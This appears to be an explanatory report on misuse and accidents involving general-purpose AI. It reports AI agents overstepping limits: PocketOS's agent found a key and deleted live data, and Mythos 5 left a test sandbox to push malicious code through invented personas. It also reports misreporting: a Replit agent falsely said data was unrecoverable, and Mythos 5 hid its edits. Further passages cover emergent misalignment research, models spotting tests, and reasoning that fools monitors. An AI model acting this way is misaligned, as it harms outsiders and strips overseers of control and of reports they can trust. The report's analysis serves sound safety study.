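Investigators can often see the harm from fake sexual images directly, because the image itself is the evidence. The International AI Safety Report cites research on 20 popular "nudify" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. Nineteen of them specialised in undressing women.

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and has it removed, identified 3,440 AI-generated videos of such abuse in 2025, up from 13 the year before. The charity can count only what its analysts find, but better searching is unlikely to explain a more than 250-fold increase. Video generators improved greatly that year, and abusers evidently took advantage.

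A mainstream product can cause the same kind of harm very quickly. At the end of 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a sample of 20,000 of the images that Grok posted over 11 days and estimated that the chatbot had produced about 3 million sexualised images, around 23,000 of which appeared to show children. The estimate includes pictures of people in swimwear or underwear, and the group did not establish how many people had consented. X restricted the feature in January 2026 after a public outcry.

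Outsiders could make this estimate only because Grok posted its pictures in public. If the same users had run an open-weight image model on their own computers, researchers would have had nothing to sample until somebody shared the results.

### What the reports miss

AI companies can watch only their own customers, and they choose which cases to publish. Anthropic said its September cases were the most notable and novel it had found, not typical misuse. They show what some people have attempted, but not how many others made similar attempts or how many Anthropic failed to notice. In the Binance theft, the thieves took over an AI tool inside the victim's network, so a supplier looking for suspicious customers might have seen only a legitimate one.

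Open-weight models leave an even larger gap, because investigators can detect private use only if the attacker leaves traces. The NCSC could connect cheap open models with the autumn attacks because organisations reported incidents to it. A survey of misuse based only on closed-model companies' reports would have missed much of what the NCSC saw, and could make closed models look like the main source of the problem simply because companies monitor their use.

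In many cases investigators also presume that AI was involved. They may infer it from the speed of an attack or the style of its code, but ordinary automated programs are fast too. People can also suspect AI in events that were not attacks. In the weeks before the FBI's December warning, outages disrupted Microsoft's services and several US government agencies. According to Skinner, officials attributed most of them to technical faults.

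Even solid evidence that attackers used AI may not show much about how much it contributed. Dream found AI coding software and traces of two Chinese models among the PHP attackers' tools, and treated the Chinese models as one clue to the attackers' nationality. The tools don't establish whether AI did most of the work or only saved a skilled team a few hours. A real break-in has no control group, so investigators have to guess what the same people would have managed without AI.

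Trends in the reports also need care, because the number of known cases will rise once agencies start asking victims about AI, even if attackers do nothing new. This is a reason to give more weight to counts that do not depend on anyone recognising AI, such as Japan's total of breach reports, although that total does not show how many breaches AI caused.

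## Why does a general-purpose system fail in ways its makers did not expect?

Accidents can happen without anyone intending harm, and engineers have long had methods for preventing them. A company that builds a lift, for example, decides how much weight it may carry and how many floors it will serve. Its engineers list what could go wrong, such as a fraying cable, and add protection against each danger. They then test the lift under conditions they have chosen, including when it is overloaded.

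*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) describes safety engineering as a repeated cycle. Engineers identify possible sources of harm, choose measures against them, judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and change the product if it is not. The cycle continues after the product goes on sale. In a mature field, judging the remaining risk may be as easy as looking up a limit in a technical standard, but no such limits exist for the newest general-purpose AI. Gipiškis and colleagues think the main difficulty in identifying dangers is making sure nobody has overlooked one.

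Listing what might go wrong with a product is much harder when it has neither a fixed purpose nor fixed operating conditions. The maker of a model might test it on letters, computer programs and medical questions, and a customer might then connect it to a warehouse's stock records. If nobody had thought of that task during testing, the maker could not have listed what might go wrong with it.

Engineers do not need to test a lift with every possible load, because a lift that safely carries 1,000 kilograms will also carry 500. This reasoning fails for language models, which may solve a hard problem and then get an easier one wrong. There are also far too many cases to test one by one. A list of 1,000 words allows 10⁶⁰ (a 1 followed by 60 zeros) different 20-word messages. Even if only one in 10³⁰ made sense, a computer that had tested a billion sensible messages a second since the Big Bang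 would have covered less than a thousandth of them.

### What a perfect test score proves

Developers can test only a sample of the ways a system might be used. Suppose a model passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure. If it failed once in every 1,000 uses, its chance of passing one test would be 0.999, and its chance of passing all 3,000 would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. A higher failure rate would make that chance even smaller. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 1 in 1,000, but cannot rule out a rate just below that.

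Statisticians call this the rule of three, because dividing 3 by the number of tests gives the limit. The table applies it to a model with 10 million uses a day.

| Tests passed without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 |

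The true number of failures may be much lower, and most may be trivial. But to rule out more than one failure a day, a developer would need to run as many tests as the model has uses in three days.

The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble the uses. Suppose that 1% of uses are of a kind that no test included, and that the model fails at 10% of them. The model would then fail 10,000 times a day, even if it never failed at anything its maker tested. More tests of the old kind would not reveal any of these failures.

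A large number of test runs may include few independent tests. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A developer who happened to choose a task from the first group and ran it 3,000 times would get a perfect score but learn nothing about the tasks that the agent always fails.

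A model may also behave differently in a test than in real use. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognize when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. METR has people review suspicious runs for this kind of cheating before it calculates an agent's score.

### Uneven skill

Bengio and colleagues call the abilities of general-purpose AI "jagged". In early 2026, leading systems could write code and answer expert-level science questions, but struggled to count the objects in a picture, reason about physical space, or recover from basic errors during long tasks. A person who can answer a doctoral-level physics question can almost certainly count the chairs in a photograph, so users who judge a model as they would judge a person will misjudge what it can do.

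Part of that list is already out of date, because agents now complete much longer tasks. METR tracks this with the time horizon, a measure introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has an agent attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve to the results to find the task length, in human time, at which the agent succeeds half the time. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do rather than its working time, because agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

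In 2025, Kwa and colleagues put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the best models' horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In May 2026, when METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's update. METR had added much longer tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

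The trend is more certain than the exact horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every variation. But people differ a lot in how long they take to do the same task, and if METR's timings were systematically off by that much, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

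An agent still fails half the time at tasks as long as its time horizon. The length of task it can complete 99% of the time would be more useful for safety, but METR does not report this. Measuring it would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can grade, and the agents it tested have done worse on messier tasks.

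A coding agent's success rate can vary widely from task to task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's own coding agents finish research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated success rate as 79% for monitoring model training, but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models and delivers their answers.

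In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam (2026) compared data from inside OpenAI and Google with forecasts that extend METR's chart. In one forecast, the best agents complete 26.7-hour tasks 80% of the time. Naam calculated that this was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which would therefore be about 12 minutes. The comparison is rough, because the 26.7 hours is an extrapolation, not a METR measurement, and some tasks in a real company may be impossible for anyone.

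OpenAI also estimates that in October 2026 its agents finished 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. If this and the 12-minute figure are both right, agents that could do nearly half of these long tasks alone still failed about a fifth of the tasks that take a person 12 minutes. The length of a task is therefore a poor guide to whether an agent will fail it. An agent may fail a short task because the task depends on unwritten knowledge that everyone in the office shares.

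The research group Epoch AI found similar unevenness when it gave models some of its own staff's work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the standards that Epoch would apply to an employee. They did better at clearly defined work, such as coding, than at work that required judgment. Epoch would have rejected or revised every result if a person had submitted it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that neither newer model met the employee standard either.

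METR's latest tests also included work that requires judgment, such as designing new tests for AI. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful. Developers can train a model intensively on mathematics and code because a computer can check the answers. They have no comparable way to train it to choose a good research question or to notice that an instruction makes no sense.

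### Agents in unfamiliar settings

Uneven skill does more damage when a model can act. An agent needs permission to do whatever its job requires, and people tend to give broader permissions to agents with more varied jobs. A coding tool that clears out old files must be able to delete files, and unless somebody limits it to certain folders, it can delete customer records too. Its maker may have tested it on projects where a folder named "old" contained unneeded files, but a rare company might use that folder for the accounts of its oldest customers, which the tool could then delete.

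A new employee in the same position might ask a colleague. An agent can also ask, but only if it treats the situation as uncertain, and the folder's name gives it no reason to. Neither the maker nor the company has all the information needed to foresee the accident, because the maker has never seen the company's files and the company may not know how the tool handles ambiguous names.

Long tasks also give an agent more chances to make errors. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, it has about a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error. At 99.9% a step, the chance is about 90%. Real agents do better than this calculation suggests when they notice and correct their errors, which they must often do to complete tasks that take a person several hours. But some steps, such as deleting the only copy of a file, cannot be undone.

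### Fluent answers and over-reliance

A model's mistakes do less harm if somebody catches them. When a person writes fluently and confidently about a subject, that is often a sign that they understand it, though not a very reliable one. It is a much less reliable sign with a language model, because the model can write equally well whether its answer is right or wrong.

In Epoch's tests, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Epoch's researchers noticed the error because they examined the work closely. Someone who read only the conclusion might have believed it, since it is plausible that models often fail.

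Such errors are harder to catch in a general-purpose system because people turn to it especially for subjects they do not know well, where they are least able to check its answers. An accountant can usually tell when a total from accounting software looks wrong, but might have little idea whether a chatbot's answer about a rash or a lease is mistaken.

Experience can also make users less careful. The Uber test car usually drove itself without trouble, and its operator stopped watching the road. Someone who gets 50 correct answers from a chatbot may decide that checking is a waste of time, even if the next question is of a kind the chatbot often gets wrong.

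### When many products share one model

Companies can build hundreds of products on one model, so a single flaw can affect all of them. Suppose ten systems each get 1% of cases wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten fail on the same case is 0.01¹⁰, or one in a hundred billion billion. If all ten are built on the same model and the errors come from that model, they could fail together on up to 1% of cases.

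When many systems rely on the same model, they make the same errors together, although the average number of errors is the same as if they used different models. If one bank's fraud filter misses a new trick, another bank's filter might normally catch it, but not if both filters share a model. A patient who checks one chatbot's advice with another built on the same model may get the same mistake twice and feel more confident in it.

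Using models from different companies to guard against errors helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they often chose the same wrong answer. On one public set of tests, a model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the companies had announced no connection between the two models.

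Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because a question may have one tempting wrong answer that people also choose. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The correlation between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 0 would mean that the errors were unrelated and 1 that they rose and fell in exact proportion. For human forecasters, the correlation is typically between 0.1 and 0.3, although that range comes from earlier research on other questions.

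A second opinion helps less when its errors are more strongly correlated with those of the first. If three forecasters make errors of similar size with a correlation of 0.2, averaging their forecasts reduces the typical error by about 32%. With the correlation measured among the three models, the reduction is only about 8%.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested language models on Colombian law. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The weaker models could outvote the best one because so many of them made the same mistakes. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a user could not have known which one.

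Companies train their models on much of the same text, which is a likely reason for these shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* also found that more accurate models made more similar errors. More accurate models may therefore still be poor at catching one another's mistakes.

### Narrow training with broad effects

When testing cannot cover every case, engineers can sometimes inspect the design. For example, a programmer can find out when an ordinary program deletes files by searching its code for the command. Developers cannot do this with a neural network, because its behaviour comes from billions of weights that nobody wrote. Most of those weights play a part in many tasks, so developers who change one behaviour may change others without noticing.

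In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found one such failure when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further on a small, specialised set of examples. All the examples were computer code with security flaws. As Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, the model then gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, and argued for eradicating humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

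In a control experiment, Betley and colleagues trained a model on the same flawed code but presented it as material for a security course, and most of the harmful answers disappeared. So the code alone was not enough to cause the effect. One interpretation is that a model trained to give flawed code to an unsuspecting user learns to behave like someone who would do that, whereas a model trained to give it to a teacher learns only to write flawed code.

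*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) offers evidence for a version of this idea. Harmful fine-tuning in four unrelated subjects drew on one shared pattern in the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a text. The model already had this pattern before the fine-tuning. Fine-tuning normally made 27.7% of the model's answers misaligned, but none were misaligned when the researchers removed the pattern from the activations throughout the process. When they added the pattern to a model that had received no harmful fine-tuning, up to 45.4% of its answers were misaligned.

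Changing the pattern changed the behaviour in both directions, which is good evidence that the pattern helps to cause the behaviour, at least in the models tested. But researchers still disagree about why narrow training has such broad effects. Domingues and colleagues describe three competing explanations: a harmful persona already present in the model, the intentions that the training examples imply, and features of the training process itself. The experiments supporting each explanation used different models and data, so nobody has been able to test the three properly against one another.

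Other teams have produced the same effect with incorrect advice instead of flawed code, and with training in which a model learned to cheat at its tasks. Some have used examples that look harmless individually, such as statements of taste in art. A developer could therefore remove every openly harmful example from the training data and still be surprised by the effect.

Researchers also disagree about how often the effect occurs. Most studies ask a model between a handful and about fifty questions, and have another AI model score each answer from 0 to 100. An answer typically counts as misaligned if it makes sense but scores below 30 for alignment. Domingues and colleagues cite research in which the rate changed substantially when the researchers changed the scoring model or the cut-off. The usual method also does not reliably distinguish a model that has become malicious from one that recommends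 something dangerous by mistake because it has become worse at everything.

Domingues and colleagues ran a stricter test, in which they fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 sets of harmful examples. They used 3,202 test items to measure eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, including deception, discrimination and hostility to humans. They left out items on the same subject as the training. For 12 of the 13 sets, they also trained a control version of each model on the same questions with good answers, and these versions showed almost no misalignment. The harmful answers, rather than the extra training itself, therefore seem to have caused the misalignment.

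Domingues and colleagues found that two models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could behave badly in very different ways. This matters to developers because a model that has started to deceive people needs a different remedy from one that has started to insult them, and a single score does not distinguish the two. But they trained each model only once on each set of examples, so some of the differences between models may be due to chance.

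The effect may be partly predictable. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found that they could use a model's activations before the narrow training to predict which questions it would answer badly afterwards. If this works for commercial models, a developer could check the most vulnerable subjects first. Preventing the effect is harder. Domingues and colleagues report that existing remedies reduce it without removing it, and that some only hide it, so that a model passes the standard tests but still misbehaves when something in the conversation triggers it.

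Companies often fine-tune general-purpose models to teach them a house style or a specialist subject. Few would deliberately train a product on thousands of examples of bad code, but their data may contain errors. When engineers change one part of an ordinary program, they can often limit their tests to the parts connected to it. Emergent misalignment suggests that a developer who fine-tunes a model to write better code should also check its medical advice.

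### Do more capable models have fewer accidents?

Many of these problems may well shrink as models improve. A model that understands instructions better will confuse fewer folders, and one that notices its own errors can correct them before anyone is harmed. The evidence of improvement is strong. Between March and October 2026, the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed without help rose from 23% to 46%, and the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its tests because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its own work.

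Better models probably fail less often at a fixed task in a familiar setting, but they may not reduce the total number of accidents, because people use them more. The failure rate of OpenAI's agents on two-to-four-hour tasks fell from 77% to 54%. If the company's staff gave the agents 43% more of these tasks, the number of failures would be the same as before. Most such failures harm nobody, since the agent leaves the task for a person to finish. But an agent that can do a day's work alone will also get jobs that nobody would have given to a chatbot in 2023, with broader permissions and more harm possible if it makes a mistake.

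People may also check a system's answers less carefully as it improves. As an invented example, suppose a tool gets 10% of its answers wrong and its wary users catch 95% of the errors. Uncaught errors then make up 0.5% of all answers. If a better version gets only 1% wrong, but its users have come to trust it and catch only 40% of the errors, uncaught errors rise to 0.6% of all answers. Users who kept checking carefully would still be much safer with the better tool.

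Making a system more capable does little to prevent failures that do not come from a lack of skill. A very capable agent can still delete the wrong records if nobody has told it which ones matter, and a misaligned model may even become more dangerous as it improves.

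## What accidents have happened, and how serious were they?

On April 24, 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car-rental firms, along with the backups. The deletion took nine seconds. The case closely resembles the imaginary one in which a coding tool wiped the customer records. It is unusually well documented because the company's founder, Jer Crane, published a long account of it.

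### Nine seconds at PocketOS

The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, where programmers test changes without touching customers' data. A login credential did not match, so the agent could not continue. It tried to solve the problem by deleting a volume, or storage area, at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.

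To do this, the agent needed a key that Railway would accept, and it found one by searching the local files, according to Particle.news' *AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. PocketOS had created the key for adding and removing web addresses, but Railway accepted it for any command, including deleting live data. The agent guessed what the deletion would affect instead of checking. Railway's system did not require confirmation, and it stored the volume's backups inside the volume, so a single command deleted both.

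PocketOS was offline for 30 hours. Rental firms lost access to their bookings and customer records, and Crane wrote that three months of reservations were gone. But *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that the company recovered its data two days later. Railway then added a delay before deletions take effect.

Railway has confirmed that the deletion happened and that its system made it too easy. Crane is our only source for most of the rest, including the agent's instructions and the effect on customers. He had a reason to blame his suppliers, since his own company had left a powerful key in a file that the agent could read.

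Crane also published what he called a confession, in which the agent listed the safety rules it had broken and wrote, "you never asked me to delete anything". The confession is weak evidence of why the agent deleted the data, because a language model asked to explain its actions will usually produce a plausible explanation, whether or not it describes what went on inside the model.

One of those rules reportedly forbade destructive actions without explicit permission, but as an instruction, it worked only if the model followed it. A key limited to web addresses would have prevented the deletion whatever the model did. A careless employee could have caused the same loss with the same key, although few employees would search for a key to get around a login problem in a test system.

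In a similar case in July 2025, an agent made by the coding company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it to change nothing. The agent then told him that he could not restore the data, but he tried anyway and succeeded. If he had believed the agent, he might have lost the data permanently.

### The television series

In October 2026, the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported what looked like a worse accident. The production company Mastiff had supposedly given an AI agent access to its server, and the agent had deleted the entire second series of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige* weeks before its premiere. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) repeated the newspaper's estimate that hundreds of days of work were lost, but noted that AI's role was in dispute. The story spread abroad through other outlets, including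 Futurism's *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026).

*No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that the broadcaster, TV4, investigated and found that a person had deleted the series by mistake, with no AI involved. A backup had also failed. The raw footage survived, but the producers had to edit the whole series again, which delayed the premiere until 2027.

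TV4 also has a stake in how the story is told, though it is not obvious why a broadcaster would prefer to blame carelessness on its own side. On the present evidence, this was not an AI accident. More work was permanently lost than in the deletion at PocketOS, but the main reason in both cases was that nobody had a recent backup that was safe from the original error.

### The attack on a software maintainer

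The most alarming accident of 2026 did far less damage. It happened in July, while AISI was testing how well AI agents could break into computers. Each agent had to find a protected piece of data, called a flag, in a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents had open internet access so they could download tools, and AISI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking.

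One agent, running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, left the simulated network and went to GitHub, a website where programmers share and develop software. There it submitted a change containing malicious code to a real open-source project unrelated to the test. This is a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker corrupts software that the intended target might later install.

A maintainer, the volunteer or employee who looks after such a project, has to approve each change. The agent researched the project's maintainers, invented several people, and used their accounts to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly questioned the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also left messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left.

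The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI's security team noticed the unsanctioned activity on July 28, when data left a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The team stopped all the tests within an hour of the alert, but the activity had begun on July 25, and nobody had been monitoring the agents as they worked.

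AISI reviewed 122 runs with seven models and found that agents had acted outside the limits of the test in ten runs. Nine of these were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms. The tenth involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI found no real-world harm, but admitted that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

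The agent wrote malicious code and invented fake people, as a criminal would. This was still an accident, because AISI wanted the agent to attack a practice network, and neither AISI nor Anthropic wanted it to attack a stranger. It would have been misuse if a criminal had told the agent to do the same things.

AISI's choices contributed. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not thought that models trained to behave well would need that instruction. In some runs, a faulty task description also led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed.

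### What happened when researchers replayed it

Mythos 5 had described the people it was attacking as "personas", meaning invented characters in the exercise. If it sincerely mistook them for characters, learning that they were real should have stopped it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replaying the attack with simulated tools that could not reach the internet.

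When the record of an agent's work grows too long, the software condenses it into a summary, and the agent continues from that. This can turn an early guess into an apparent fact. The original summary used words such as "persona" and "sim", so the agent would have read its own assumption as part of the task description.

The researchers replaced the misleading words in the summary from just before the agent submitted the malicious code. They also added as many as 16 clarifications, including one that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. In some runs they let the agent continue, and in others they asked it directly whether the attack would be acceptable.

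With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the rules. Yet it continued the attack in all 25 runs with 16 clarifications. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in three of 25 runs. They counted preparing an attack as continuing, so not every run ended with an attempt to do harm. They note that in ordinary use the user or developer would give such a prohibition, and a model might give it more weight than one in a summary.

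The agent had the relevant facts and could state the right conclusion when asked, so a lack of information does not explain its behaviour. In Google DeepMind's terms, the behaviour therefore looks more like misalignment than a mistake.

Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for treating the maintainer as fictional. When asked about this directly, it pointed in 90% of its answers to a file of instructions for AI coding assistants in the maintainer's project, though many real programmers have such files. In 12%, it cited the computer's clock, which correctly showed 2026. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of bad argument, all of which supported the conclusion that let the agent carry on.

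They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded the model for reaching conclusions that help it complete tasks. They acknowledge that their evidence for this is indirect, since they did not know how Anthropic had trained the model. The pattern is a safety problem even if their explanation is wrong. A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning may find an orderly argument that the target is simulated and let the attack pass. Anthropic concluded that one of its own monitors would probably have missed a similar incident for this reason.

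Other models also attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that an attack would hurt someone. Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges to measure how common this was. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
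| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

These figures do not predict how often the models would attack strangers in ordinary use. Every run was a hacking challenge that began with a record of failed attempts, and the models had no hacking filters. GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote in 89% of its runs that its tools were returning invented results, so it might behave differently on the real internet. Opus 4.8 usually reached its text limit before it ran out of turns, so it might have attacked more often in longer runs.

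Models can also score low for different reasons. When Opus 5 held back, it mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or outside the rules. GPT-5.5 never delivered malicious code, but it usually stopped because of a practical obstacle. A more capable model with the same disposition might get past that obstacle.

Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5, but they also wrote more often that they might be in a test of their behaviour, which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of tests explains the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute it to the training. Only evidence from situations that a model does not recognise as tests could show which explanation is right.

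### Other tests that reached real systems

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four incidents, found in the company's own records, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened in hacking tests built by the same outside partner. The instructions said that Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but the tests were misconfigured and had internet access.

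These models were less at fault than Mythos 5 was in AISI's test, because they had been given false information. But they went further and got into the systems. OpenAI's models also got into Hugging Face's systems in July, and Järviniemi and colleagues cite similar incidents with models from Meta and Google. An error in a test of hacking ability is dangerous because the agent has been told to break into something and its usual restraints may be off.

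### False statements in court and in medicine

Most people will never give an AI agent access to a database, but many rely on what a chatbot tells them. In 2023, a judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for submitting a brief that cited six court decisions invented by ChatGPT. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it had replied that it was.

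Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of cases in which courts have dealt with material invented by AI. It had passed 500 cases by the end of 2025. The usual result is embarrassment, a fine or a delay. But in 2025 an appeals court in the US state of Georgia threw out an order in a divorce case because the trial judge had relied on decisions that AI had apparently invented.

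Courts are good at catching this kind of error because the other side has a strong motive to look up every citation, and the judge can publish what happened. No opponent checks the answer when a patient asks a chatbot for advice.

In 2025, doctors in Seattle described a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced his table salt with sodium bromide, which is poisonous if taken for long. He ate it for three months, arrived at hospital with paranoia and hallucinations, and later recovered. The doctors never saw his conversation. When they asked an older version of ChatGPT a similar question, it suggested bromide without a specific health warning.

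Bromide poisoning is so rare that doctors will write an article about a single case. But if a chatbot's bad advice leads someone to see a doctor a week too late about a common illness, probably nobody will connect the delay with the chatbot. The number of known legal cases therefore does not show that false statements do more harm in law than in medicine.

### What incident collections can show

Several organisations collect reports of AI accidents and misuse. The AI Incident Database is a public archive that editors build largely from news stories. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that gathers news automatically and uses AI to sort and summarise it.

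Such collections help people learn what kinds of accident are possible. An engineer who reads about PocketOS, for example, can check whether her own company's backups are in the same place as its data. The collections are much less useful for estimating how common accidents are, because they include an accident only if somebody notices it, attributes it to AI and tells a journalist, and few companies volunteer that they have deleted their customers' records.

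News reports also contain errors, and first reports tend to contain the most. The AI-written summary in the monitor's entry, OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), records "significant data loss", although PocketOS got its data back. A collection based on the first stories about the Swedish series would include an AI accident that apparently never happened.

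To work out how often agents cause accidents, we also need to know how much people use them. If reported accidents doubled while use grew tenfold, the accident rate would have fallen, provided that the same share of accidents reached the press. Nobody outside the AI companies knows how many jobs agents do, or how many of those jobs go wrong.

The companies can search their own records, as Anthropic did after its incidents. It first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three incidents. It later found a fourth in a set of transcripts that the first search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, mostly from tests and training, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

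An accident rate means little unless we know what the agents were doing and what they could reach. The four cases came from 481 million transcripts, and in most of those the model had no opportunity to reach a real system. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 had a hard task and an open connection, and it broke the rules in about one run in five.

### How serious the accidents have been

Most of the known losses from general-purpose AI have been local, and the victims have recovered at least part of what they lost. But the man in Seattle could have died, and lawsuits blame chatbots for deaths among vulnerable users. The most serious accident described above, the Uber crash, involved a narrow system that controlled a heavy car.

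How badly a system behaves can therefore be a poor guide to how much harm it does. Mythos 5 deceived strangers for days and did no known damage, while the agent at PocketOS made a guess during a routine task and shut down a company for 30 hours. The harm depended more on what each system could access and whether a person or safeguard blocked it.

Google DeepMind's safety researchers argued in 2025 that plain mistakes are less likely to cause severe harm than misuse or misalignment, because no adversary causes them and ordinary precautions should prevent most of the worst outcomes. The PocketOS case fits this view, since Railway could greatly reduce the danger by adding a delay.

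But the argument assumes that people take the precautions. Crane complained that the industry was connecting agents to live systems faster than it was building safety measures, and his own company was an example. If an agent saves a firm a lot of time, the firm will be tempted to give it more access before anyone has checked every key.

Past losses also depended on what people allowed agents to do. An agent that can only edit a website cannot stop a hospital's pharmacy system, whatever errors it makes. The same error will do more harm once agents run payments, factories or power grids, and it may happen too quickly for a person to step in.

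Wider use of agents can make permanent losses more common even if the agents' permissions stay the same. Suppose agents do 10 million jobs a day in which they could delete important data, they do so by mistake in one job in a million, and the owners recover the data in 99 cases out of 100. There would be ten accidents a day, but only one permanent loss every ten days. If use grew tenfold, there would be a permanent loss every day. These numbers are invented, but they show why we can infer little about the worst future accidents from a short record of mostly recoverable ones.

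Recovery has usually depended on something outside the agent's control. Railway was able to restore the data, and a maintainer was free to reject the agent's code. An agent with broad enough permissions could delete the last copy of the data or approve its own code, which could make even a simple mistake permanent.

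## Would narrower systems be safer?

A program that only reads chest scans cannot delete a company's database or write a fraudster's letters, so building more narrow systems should reduce misuse and accidents to the extent that generality causes them. Narrow systems can still be dangerous, however. Uber's self-driving software was narrow, and its test car killed someone. We have to separate generality from other properties that often come with it, such as the power to act without supervision, to find out how much it matters.

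### The case for a fixed purpose

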